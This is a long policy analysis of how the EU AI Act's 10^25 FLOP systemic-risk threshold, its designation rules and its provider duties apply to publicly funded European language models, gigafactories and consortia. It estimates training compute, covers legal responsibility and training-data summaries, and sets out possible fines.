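OpenEuroLLM's flagship models do not exist yet, so there is no token count to put into the formula. The project's grant of just over 10 million GPU-hours gives a rough upper bound on training compute. If the consortium used 10 million hours on a single model at 40 percent utilisation, chips like Nvidia's A100, with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, would deliver about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The newer H100, with a peak of 989 trillion, would deliver about 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk line. On H100s, any utilisation above 28 percent would be enough to cross it.

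The consortium does not plan to do this. The grant is split across four supercomputers with different chips and must cover several models, and part of it goes to experiments that would not count toward the systemic-risk line. GPUs can also run much more slowly in practice. TildeOpen used 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI, one of the four machines, which works out to about 67 trillion operations per second per GPU, given the compute in the table. At that speed, the whole grant would provide only 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as ALIA-40b used.

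A large model trained mainly on H100-class chips could still come fairly close to the systemic-risk line. Half of the grant, at 40 percent utilisation, would bring its training compute to about the level of Apertus 1.5.

### Designation below the line

Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office.

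Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its capabilities, including benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
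- the number of registered end users.

Today's public models are too far behind the best commercial ones in capabilities to give the Commission much reason to designate them. Reach is the more interesting criterion for a public model, since a government could build one into services that millions of people use. But Apertus has only about 70 known outside deployments, far short of 10,000 business users.

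User counts also work poorly for open models, because firms can run downloaded copies without registering. According to swiss-ai, people who download Apertus 1.5 from its official page must share an e-mail address and user name with the developers. The developers still cannot tell from this which of them are EU businesses or how many people use each copy.

A designated provider takes on the extra duties as soon as the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months it can ask for a reassessment, giving new and detailed reasons, and it can ask again six months after a refusal.

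The Act also has a gap for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model meets the legal definition of a model with systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, even if the Commission has not designated it. But the duty to notify the Commission currently depends on compute, so the developer would have to recognise that its model meets the definition, or the Commission would have to find out.

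### Contesting the presumption

A provider whose model crosses the line can argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. It must make this case when it notifies the European Commission, and it bears the burden of proof. The most promising argument is that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The Commission asks for benchmark results or, if training is still under way, forecasts of them, and strongly advises providers to add details of the model's design, data and training. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question, which will be harder for a model far above the line than for one just over it.

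The Commission does not tie "the most advanced models" to a fixed level of capability, so a model that would have qualified in 2023 might not in 2026. If the next Apertus crossed the systemic-risk line with benchmark scores as low as the first version's, its makers would probably have a good case against classifying it as a systemic risk.

Safeguards do not help a provider avoid the classification. In the Commission's view, a model whose risks are under control still has those risks, and the provider should present its safeguards as part of its duty to mitigate them. The provider must meet the extra duties while the Commission considers its arguments against classification. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

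### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It prefers compute for now because compute combines model size and data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. They can also do so before training begins, whereas benchmark scores come later and are easier to distort, even by accident, as happened with Soofi S.

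Critics point out that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names greater efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a model's successes at practice tasks. Distillation is a particular problem for the EU's method because the Commission leaves the parent model's training out of the total, so a small model can acquire much of a large one's ability while its official compute stays low. Models that reason at length before answering raise a related problem, since the compute they use after training does not count.

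The public models are a useful test of compute as a proxy for capability. ALIA-40b used about six times as much compute as TildeOpen, yet in tests by Bergmanis and colleagues it led by less than a point on general knowledge and trailed by about 4 points on school exams and 8 on reading comprehension. Tilde may have chosen tests that suit its own model, but six times the compute should still have given ALIA-40b a clear lead on at least one of them.

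Alibaba's Qwen-3-30B-A3B far outscored Apertus in the EuroLLM team's science, mathematics and programming tests, with about a tenth of the first Apertus 70B's training compute. It uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and Alibaba reports about 36 trillion training tokens for the Qwen-3 family, so the formula gives roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Alibaba used larger Qwen models to help train it, so part of the difference in scores reflects compute that this total leaves out.

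On this evidence, compute is a poor guide to which of two models is more capable, even when one has used ten times as much as the other. Apertus looks closer to the frontier by compute than by its test results. This matters less if the compute line only decides which models the Commission looks at first, and designation and rebuttal can correct mistakes. But both require someone to assess what a model can do, so the line only postpones the need for evaluation.

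### Could the threshold change?

Article 51(3), as reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It makes these changes by delegated act, a rule that it adopts on its own but that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

France and Germany have pushed for a higher line to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and the Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts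 and governments were urging an update and that tens of models would probably pass the line within months. The AI Omnibus of July 2026 did not change the line.

The critics disagree about whether it is worse for the line to catch too many models or to miss capable ones. Companies and governments that want a higher line argue that 10^25 FLOP catches too many models that are no longer near the frontier. If the arguments about efficiency and distillation are right, it also misses capable models below it, and raising the line would make that worse unless the Commission added a test of capability. A higher line would change little for today's public models. Apertus 1.5, for example, would be at about 7 percent of a 10^26 FLOP line and would need some 238 trillion training tokens to cross it.

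## Could gigafactories and EU frontier projects produce a public model with systemic risk?

A gigafactory is a very large AI computing centre that the EU wants industry to build with some public money. A training run using all of a large gigafactory would pass 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, in about three days. None exists yet, and the first will probably open in 2028. Public developers may pass the threshold sooner, because Europe's existing supercomputers are already fast enough. Apertus and EUROPA are the most likely to do so first. EUROPA is a consortium that won EU computing time in June 2026 to build a very large open model.

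### From AI factories to gigafactories

EuroHPC and its member countries are setting up 19 AI factories, public supercomputing centres that also support start-ups and researchers. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which gave EuroHPC the legal basis for gigafactories, describes the best AI factories as suited to "mainly middle-range AI models". A gigafactory should handle very large models from development to large-scale inference, which means running a finished model for its users. It needs at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factory.

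In June 2026, EuroHPC gave bidders more exact numbers in slides that it marked as preliminary and non-binding. The slides, EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), count chips in Nvidia H100 equivalents and divide the call into two lots. Lot 1 is for four medium-scale sites that start with at least 25,000 chips and grow to 75,000. Lot 2 is for three large sites that start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. The final tender specifications contain the same full-scale figures, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

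Gigafactories also differ in who controls them. Industrial consortia will build and run the sites, and the EU and the member states will buy part of the computing time. The consortia can sell the rest, subject to security checks on their customers.

### How the money is shared

The EU may pay up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and one or more participating states must at least match its contribution. The consortium pays the rest and the running costs. This public funding does not cover the building or general site utilities, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*. In return, the EU and the states receive computing time in proportion to what they paid for the equipment.

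The EU can give a medium-scale site up to €100 million in its first phase and €400 million in its second, and a large site up to €200 million and €800 million. EU funding for all seven sites could reach €5 billion, or €10 billion with the states' matching money. The Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors, according to its press release, reprinted in CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

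Only about €1 billion of the EU's money is secure. The rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which the member states have yet to agree on. A consortium therefore has to plan a 100,000-chip site while the public buyers have committed money for only the first 40,000 chips.

### Where the plan stands

The European Commission's informal call for AI gigafactories in 2025 drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to its *AI Gigafactories*. EuroHPC had planned to open the formal call in February 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) is dated 30 July. Bids were due on 12 November.

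In October EuroHPC extended the deadline to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived at that point, though bidders for large contracts often submit at the last moment. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium-scale sites to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to finish their budget procedures, as it explains in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On 25 November it extended the deadline for large sites to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). Both lots are therefore still open in early December 2026, and EuroHPC has chosen no sites.

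Some of the bidders are known. Spain's consortium for a large site includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, Telefónica, the construction company ACS and the AI company Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Spain and Portugal have been negotiating a joint bid. Portugal has secured a grid connection for its part and authorised up to €200 million for computing time between 2027 and 2033. The Portuguese government estimates the total investment in its part at about €4 billion, according to ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026). In Czechia, the telecoms company České Radiokomunikace wants to expand a data centre it is already building near Prague.

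EuroHPC still aims to choose the winners in early 2027. They must start operating within 18 months of signing their contracts, so a consortium that signs in spring 2027 could open as late as autumn 2028. Expansion to full size may take another year and depends on the new budget. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said she hoped projects could start within a year, which fits the Commission's plan to begin construction in 2027. Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* misinterprets her as saying that the first site will be ready in December 2027.

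### How quickly a site could reach the line

At 40 percent utilisation, an H100-class chip performs about 4 × 10^14 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. A site with 100,000 of these chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

| Computing capacity | Chips (H100 equivalents) | FLOP per day | Days to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-scale site, first phase | 25,000 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 11.6 |
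| Large site, first phase | 40,000 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 7.2 |
| Medium-scale site, full size | 75,000 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.9 |
| Large site, full size | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.9 |
| The EU's maximum share of a full-size large site | 17,000 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 17 |

The last row matters most for a public model, because no public developer is likely to get a whole site. The EU's share alone would cross the systemic-risk threshold in two and a half weeks. That share is 17 percent if the equipment for a large site's first phase costs about €1.2 billion, since €200 million is available for that phase. If the equipment costs more, the share is smaller.

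The first row roughly describes a machine Europe already has. According to the Commission, a medium-scale site must start with at least as many advanced chips as the most powerful current AI factory, and EuroHPC puts that minimum at 25,000. The whole machine could therefore reach 10^25 FLOP in under two weeks. Even 2,048 H100-class chips, the most GPUs BSC used for ALIA-40b, would take only about 141 days. Public models have stayed below that threshold because their developers received too little time on these machines or chose to train smaller models.

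A gigafactory would make it possible to train a model far above the systemic-risk threshold. Running all 100,000 chips for three months would provide about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 15 times the external estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

### What else a training run needs

Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100-class chips. At an illustrative €2 an hour, that would cost €14 million, well below OpenEuroLLM's budget of €37.4 million. But besides the final run, developers also pay for staff, data and many smaller experiments.

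A shortage of data would not necessarily prevent the training of a larger model. OpenEuroLLM has already trained Prelude on about 10 trillion tokens, and a model with 167 billion parameters, all of them active, would exceed the AI Act's compute threshold for presuming systemic risk if trained on that amount. The shortage of text in smaller European languages limits how well a model writes them, but a developer can still make up the rest of the training data with English and code.

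Staff may be harder to find. When thousands of chips work on one model, they must exchange results constantly, and a single failure can interrupt the run. OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude on 1,024 GPUs, and a run on 17,000 would need experience that few engineers in European public research have had a chance to gain.

The chips will mostly come from American companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. According to EuroHPC's slides, consortia that buy American chips must comply with any US restrictions on their use.

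### Who would use the sites?

EuroHPC expects researchers, public bodies and businesses, especially start-ups and other small firms, to use the gigafactories. The amended regulation makes the EU's share of computing time free for public bodies and for many publicly funded research projects. It also reserves some of that share for EU-funded research projects and gives them priority in scheduling. A university consortium could therefore train a model there without paying for the computing time.

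Article 12b(11) offers a more direct route to a very large public model. It allows the EU to hold an EU-wide competition for European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models" and give the winners free computing time. The winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, researchers and businesses. The EU does not have to hold the competition, but the legislators clearly had large open models in mind.

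Most of the capacity will remain commercial, because public money covers at most about a third of the computing equipment. Consortia may also sign up anchor customers, large buyers whose contracts help finance a site, and these can include international hyperscalers (very large cloud companies). Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the Czech bidder has signed agreements with Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts of its capacity.

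Demand for training may be weak. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's report, cites industry experts who say that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They put current demand at about 30 percent for training and 70 percent for running models, and they object to a requirement to split gigafactory capacity equally between the two. The experts are unnamed, their claims are second-hand, and some of them may be hoping for better terms. But if they are right, public developers might get training time more easily, because fewer paying customers would compete for it.

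### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

On 13 February 2026, without waiting for the gigafactories, the Commission and EuroHPC launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a single-winner competition to support a large model. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) gives the aim as a model that outperforms the state of the art on a range of tasks. *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*, published by CINECA, the Italian centre that hosts Leonardo, lists the requirements as at least 400 billion parameters, open weights and compliance with the AI Act.

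Applications closed on 13 April (EuroHPC JU, 2026), and on 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The Commission promises an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages that performs "at the forefront of global AI capabilities" (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn is private, but a model trained mainly on EuroHPC machines would still be a public model in the sense used here.

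The requirements have grown quickly. The Large AI Grand Challenge, an earlier competition that began in November 2023, required only 30 billion parameters, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. Its four winners shared €1 million and 8 million hours on LUMI and Leonardo, according to LUMI. If each winner received 2 million GPU-hours on chips like Nvidia's A100, it could train a model with about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 9 percent of the systemic-risk threshold.

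EUROPA receives up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. That would be enough for 10^25 FLOP if the total exceeds the equivalent of about 32,000 H100s. It probably does, since EuroHPC has bought 12 supercomputers and, by its figures, the most powerful AI factory has the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. But EUROPA may receive less than 2.5 percent, and part of the time will go to experiments and failed runs that do not count towards the 10^25 threshold.

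### Would 400 billion parameters cross the line?

The answer depends on how many of those parameters are active for each token, because the compute formula counts only active parameters. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse model, usually called a mixture-of-experts model, uses only a few of its many groups of parameters.

The table compares two hypothetical models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same number used for the first Apertus 70B. In the sparse model, a tenth of the parameters are active, the same proportion as in Alibaba's Qwen-3-30B-A3B.

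| Model with 400 billion parameters | Active per token | Training compute | Share of 10^25 | H100-class chip hours | Would cross at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 360% | 25 million | 4.2 trillion tokens |
| Sparse | 40 billion | 3.6 × 10^24 | 36% | 2.5 million | 42 trillion tokens |

The dense model would cross the threshold after training on less than half of the text BSC used for ALIA-40b. The sparse model would need less compute than Apertus, despite having nearly six times as many parameters. It would reach only 86 percent of the threshold even if trained on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reports for the Qwen-3 family.

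EUROPA's model will probably be sparse. The Commission recommended mixture-of-experts designs in its call, and training a dense model on 15 trillion tokens with 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's network would require the network to have about 114,000 H100 equivalents, far more than it is likely to have. The February wording, "a computational capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters", is hard to interpret but does not seem to require 400 billion active parameters.

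A sparse EUROPA model could therefore end up above or below the compute threshold. With 60 billion active parameters, for example, it would cross the threshold after training on about 28 trillion tokens. If it stayed below but performed as well as promised, the Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk.

### The next Apertus and OpenEuroLLM's larger model

The Apertus roadmap schedules version 2 for 2027. If its developers continue training the existing 70B model, they will start at 71 to 76 percent of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, depending on how they count past training. If they instead train a new dense model from scratch on the 17 trillion tokens used for version 1.5, it would cross the threshold at just under 100 billion parameters. Either step would be modest compared with EUROPA's plans. The team trains on Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, so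 it does not depend on the gigafactory timetable.

OpenEuroLLM is further from the systemic-risk threshold. If one of its planned flagship models were dense and trained on as many tokens as Prelude, it would need about 18 times Prelude's parameters to cross the threshold. The project's grant of 10 million GPU-hours could cover that training run, but the run would use about 70 percent of the grant even on H100-class chips, and the consortium plans to spread its hours over several models.

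### Will public models stay small?

Most public developers do not aim for the frontier, and the tasks their models do best do not seem to require a frontier model. EuroLLM, with only 22 billion parameters, comes close to the best open-weight models in translation. A larger model would also cost more to run, which matters to a canton or a ministry with its own servers. The extra legal duties above the systemic-risk threshold are another reason to stay small, and a team at 90 percent of the threshold might well stop there.

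On the other hand, the threshold is fixed while computing capacity grows, and 7 million chip hours is no longer extraordinary for a public project. The Commission has asked for a frontier model, awarded computing time for it and obtained a legal basis for giving away more. Apertus is already close to the threshold, though its developers were not trying to reach the frontier. Developers also tend to use the capacity they receive, and a government that has spent hundreds of millions of euros on computing time will want results.

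The second view seems somewhat more likely to be right, at least about compute. If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, a public model will probably cross it by the end of 2028, most likely after training on an existing supercomputer. Such a model is much less likely to match the capabilities of the best commercial ones, given that Apertus's test results are far below what its compute would suggest.

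The first test will come when EUROPA publishes its model's active parameters and number of training tokens, which are enough to estimate its training compute. The second will be the size of Apertus 2. For the gigafactories, it will matter whether the 2028 budget funds the second phase and whether EuroHPC opens a competition for open frontier models. If both models finish well below the compute threshold for systemic risk and the public share of the first gigafactories is used mainly to run existing models, those who expect public models to stay small will have been right.

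## Who is legally responsible when universities, consortia or ministries build a model?

The university, supercomputing centre or ministry that publishes a model under its own name is normally legally responsible for it under the AI Act. This is true even if the model is publicly funded or free. Responsibility is harder to assign when many partners publish under one project name, or when a public body further trains a company's open model. The Act's exclusion for scientific research probably does not cover a model that anyone can download and use commercially, even if a university built it.

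### What makes someone a provider

A provider develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. EuroHPC does neither when it lends a supercomputer to a project, so it is not the provider of the resulting model.

*Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines placing a model on the market as supplying it for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment. The Commission interprets this broadly, to include offering a model for download, running it as a cloud service or building it into an application. Purely internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A tax authority that trained its own model and used it to choose which returns to audit would therefore probably be a provider, even if nobody outside the authority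 received a copy.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a widely used website on the Act, summarises the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models in its *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Under the guidelines, if a contractor develops a model and its client puts it on the market, the client is the provider. Developers who upload a model to somebody else's repository remain responsible for it, as the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* also notes. Hugging Face, where most developers of open models publish them, does not take over their duties.

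The table applies these rules to the ways in which public bodies build models.

| Situation | Likely provider |
|---|---|
| A university trains a model and publishes it under its own name | The university |
| A supercomputing centre only supplies computing time | The project that publishes the model |
| A supercomputing centre develops a model and publishes it under its own name | The supercomputing centre |
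| A ministry pays a contractor and publishes the model under the ministry's name | The ministry |
| Several partners publish a model under a project name | The coordinator or the consortium, depending on their contracts |

Spain's ALIA could fit more than one row. BSC develops the models and publishes the files and model cards, which makes it the most likely provider. But ALIA is also the name of a government project, and a state secretariat oversees its funding and policy. One could argue that the Spanish government is the provider because it has BSC develop the models as a contractor and releases them under a government brand. The agreement between BSC and the secretariat would probably settle which of them is the provider.

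Legal responsibility is clearer in Poland. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, lists the Ministry of Digital Affairs as the provider of PLLuM, the Polish public model.

A ministry can also become responsible for a model by accident. Some foreign developers don't allow their models to be used in the EU. If a ministry builds such a model into a chatbot for residents anyway, the Commission regards the ministry as the provider of both the model and the chatbot, according to the Future of Life Institute.

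### Consortia

Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. OpenEuroLLM's coordinator is Charles University in Prague, but the 20 partners publish under the project's name, which is an argument for treating the consortium as the provider.

The definition of a provider includes people, companies, public authorities and any "other body", so a consortium without legal personality could perhaps qualify. But in most legal systems such a group cannot own money or sign a contract, so the Commission would presumably turn to the coordinator or individual members for a response.

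The partners can avoid most of this uncertainty by naming the provider in their consortium agreement. They will have to choose one anyway when they publish a training-data summary, because the AI Office's template has fields for the provider's name and contact details.

### When does research stop being exempt?

Two of the Act's exclusions could protect a university. Article 2(6), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 2*, exempts models with the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts work on a model before it reaches the market. This exemption applies to OpenEuroLLM's many small test models, for example, as long as the consortium does not share them with others.

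Article 2(8) clearly stops applying once a developer places a model on the market. In the version published by the Future of Life Institute, Recital 25 of the Act's explanatory introduction confirms this for AI systems that result from research. It is less clear whether a university that uploads a model alongside a scientific paper has placed it on the market.

Wernick and Meding (2025), of the University of Tübingen, argue in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that the Act's research exemption may not cover publishing a model. The exemption, Article 2(6), refers to putting a model into service, which means supplying it for a first use, but does not mention placing it on the market. They read it as covering use within a research institution or by a direct research partner. They object to the possible exclusion of publication because major machine-learning conferences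 encourage authors to publish code and models, and they want lawmakers to protect the practice.

Article 3 defines "putting into service" only for AI systems, so it is unclear what Article 2(6) means for a model on its own. The definition of general-purpose models contains a separate exception for research, development and prototyping, but this also ends when the model reaches the market.

Wernick and Meding also give counterarguments. Freedom of science is a fundamental right in the EU, and the Act's recitals include a commitment to respect it. One could also see the Act as a product-safety law that should apply to the output of industry, not research.

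A university's best argument is that it does not engage in commercial activity. Under the Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules, this is judged case by case, based on how regularly the supplier provides products, the products' characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Non-profit organisations can engage in commercial activity, but charities and hobbyists that supply products only occasionally do not.

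This argument might work for a doctoral student who uploads one experimental model. It is much weaker for the main public projects, which release one version after another, often with companies among the partners. Their Apache 2.0 licences allow commercial use, and governments fund them partly so that firms and public services will build on the models.

The "experimental research" label on BSC's fine-tuned ALIA-40b may help to show what BSC intended, but it can hardly make research the model's "sole purpose" when companies may freely use it. Wernick and Meding advise researchers to allow access only for research and to make users agree to that limit. They admit that this advice does not work well for general-purpose models.

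A research-only licence would also remove the model's exemption from the two documentation duties, because the Commission does not regard a licence that bans commercial use as open source. If a court then rejected the research argument, the university would have more obligations than if it had used Apache 2.0. According to the Future of Life Institute, a developer also loses the exemption by offering a model free to academics but selling licences to companies, or by charging for access to a hosted version. Optional paid support is acceptable if the model itself remains free and fully usable.

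### Training somebody else's model further

Many public bodies have neither the money nor the need to train a model from scratch, so they take a company's open-weight model and continue training it on text in their own language. Under the Commission's one-third rule, they become providers only if the extra training takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

If the number of parameters stays the same, the rule can be applied by counting training tokens. PLLuM's developers, for example, made its first versions by training open models from Meta and the French company Mistral on more Polish text. Meta trained one of these models, Llama 3.1, on about 15 trillion tokens, so the Polish team would have reached the threshold at about 5 trillion more. It had collected about 150 billion tokens of Polish text, or 1 percent of Meta's total.

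Mistral has not published the number of training tokens for its 12-billion-parameter NeMo model, another starting point for PLLuM. When a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines use a fixed threshold of a third of 10^23 FLOP instead. One pass through 150 billion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a third of that threshold. On these numbers, the makers of the first PLLuM models were not providers under the rule on modified models.

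Poland's ministry has nevertheless published a training-data summary for a 12-billion-parameter version whose number, 2512, suggests it dates from December 2025. The developers may have trained that version for much longer, or the ministry may have published the summary as a precaution.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The company that made the original model remains responsible for the rest. If the modifier stays below the threshold, nobody has to publish a summary of the added data, even if that data is what makes the model useful in Polish.

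The rule produces odd results because the limit depends on how much compute was used to train the original model. Somebody who builds on Latvia's TildeOpen becomes a provider after training it on about 670 billion more tokens, since Tilde used only 2 trillion. Somebody who modifies Meta's Llama 3 405B can use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP before becoming a provider, which is more than the threshold for presuming systemic risk in a new model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute. Compute is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, though a lower limit would turn thousands of small developers into providers.

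### The duty that outsiders can check

Even open-source providers must publish a training-data summary, and this is the easiest duty for outsiders to check. The AI Accountability Lab grades the summaries it can find.

The AI Accountability Lab asks up to 242 questions about each summary, according to its *Methodology*. They cover every field in the AI Office's template, including public datasets, websites the provider crawled, user data and synthetic data. The lab weights each question from 1 to 25 by importance. A traceable provider name, for example, counts five times as much as a correctly formatted date.

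The answers are converted into two percentage scores. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score measures whether people can find the summary and understand it well enough to act on it, for example to find out whether a developer has used their work. A score of at least 95% earns an A+, at least 60% a C+ and less than 25% an F.

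The researchers acknowledge that the weights reflect their own judgement. They also assume that a statement is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it. A high grade therefore shows that a summary is informative, but the lab has not checked it against the training data.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that most summaries had received a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. The researchers complained that many documents were very hard to find and that providers often named the web archive Common Crawl without giving the version. No provider had listed the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them.

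By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab also listed 46 other models that it thought needed a summary but did not seem to have one. All 46 come from companies, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral.

| Model | Maker | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, first version | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
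| Luciole Base | OpenLLM France | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Luciole Instruct 1.1 | OpenLLM France | A | B+ |
| Domyn Large | Domyn | B+ | B+ |
| PLLuM-12B, base version | Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs | B+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
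| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The public models get much better grades than those of the large companies. Openness probably explains this better than public ownership, since the only model family with an A+ in both columns comes from Pleias, a French company that trains on openly licensed text. A developer that already publishes its data loses nothing by describing it, while a company that treats its data as a trade secret or faces copyright lawsuits has good reason to be vague. PLLuM's lower grade for usefulness shows that a public provider can also publish a summary that is hard to use.

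Domyn's result is a modestly good sign for EUROPA, the consortium it leads, but a summary for a much larger model will be harder to write.

The lab lists EuroLLM and ALIA neither among the published summaries nor among the missing ones, and does not explain why. The deadline may explain the absence of some of their models. The first EuroLLM-9B came out in 2024, so its makers have until August 2027 to publish a summary. The same would apply to ALIA-40b if BSC published it before August 2025, which seems likely because the government announced ALIA that January. The deadline does not explain the absence of EuroLLM-22B, which was released in 2026.

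A simpler explanation is that the lab has not looked at these models yet. It calls its list of missing summaries preliminary and asks readers to send in any it has overlooked. OpenEuroLLM's Prelude, TildeOpen and Soofi S are absent from its lists too. Absence from the lists is therefore no evidence that any of these developers has broken the law or complied with it. Publishing the training data would not replace a summary in the required format.

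### What a public provider could have to pay

The Act caps fines at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers with a turnover of up to €500 million therefore all face the same maximum fine of €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion.

| Project | Stated budget | €15 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million | 40% |
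| ALIA, development phase | About €10 million | 150% |
| Amalia (Portugal) | €5.5 million | 273% |

A public project is very unlikely to receive a fine near the maximum. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and whether the fine is proportionate. It must present its preliminary findings to the provider and hear the provider before it decides. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

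A university that had reasonable grounds to rely on the research exclusion could argue that it was not negligent. That argument would be much weaker if the university had ignored a letter from the Commission. Failing to answer a request for documents, supplying misleading information and refusing access to a model for an evaluation are separate grounds for a fine.

Article 101 gives public bodies no special treatment. It lacks two rules found in Article 99, which sets fines mainly for AI systems. Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far its own public authorities can be fined, and, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* shows, the percentage of turnover applies only "if the offender is an undertaking", meaning a body engaged in economic activity. Poland could therefore shield its ministry from some fines over a chatbot, but apparently not from a fine over PLLuM. It is also unclear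 whether a university's income counts as turnover. If it does, the maximum fine would be higher for universities that take in more than €500 million a year.

The Act has no rule on how consortium members should share a fine. If the Commission treated Charles University as OpenEuroLLM's provider, it would fine the university. The university would then have to recover money from the other partners under their agreement. If the agreement did not cover fines, it might get nothing back, even if another partner had chosen the data or written the faulty documentation. The project's grant would be little help, since it is meant for research and development and most of it may already be spent.

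A fine also does not compensate people harmed by a model. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but later withdrew it, as Wernick and Meding note. Those people must rely on product-liability rules or ordinary national law, and would often find it easier to sue the hospital or public office that used the model than the consortium that trained it.

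## What does EU law ask of a Swiss model such as Apertus?

The AI Act applies to Apertus because its developers offer it for download in the EU, even though they work in Switzerland. For now, they must meet roughly the same requirements as an open-source developer in Paris, mainly a training-data summary and a copyright policy. If they trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, they would also need a representative in the EU and have to meet the requirements for models with systemic risk. The Commission could fine them for a breach, but it would have trouble collecting the fine in Switzerland.

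### Why the Act reaches Switzerland

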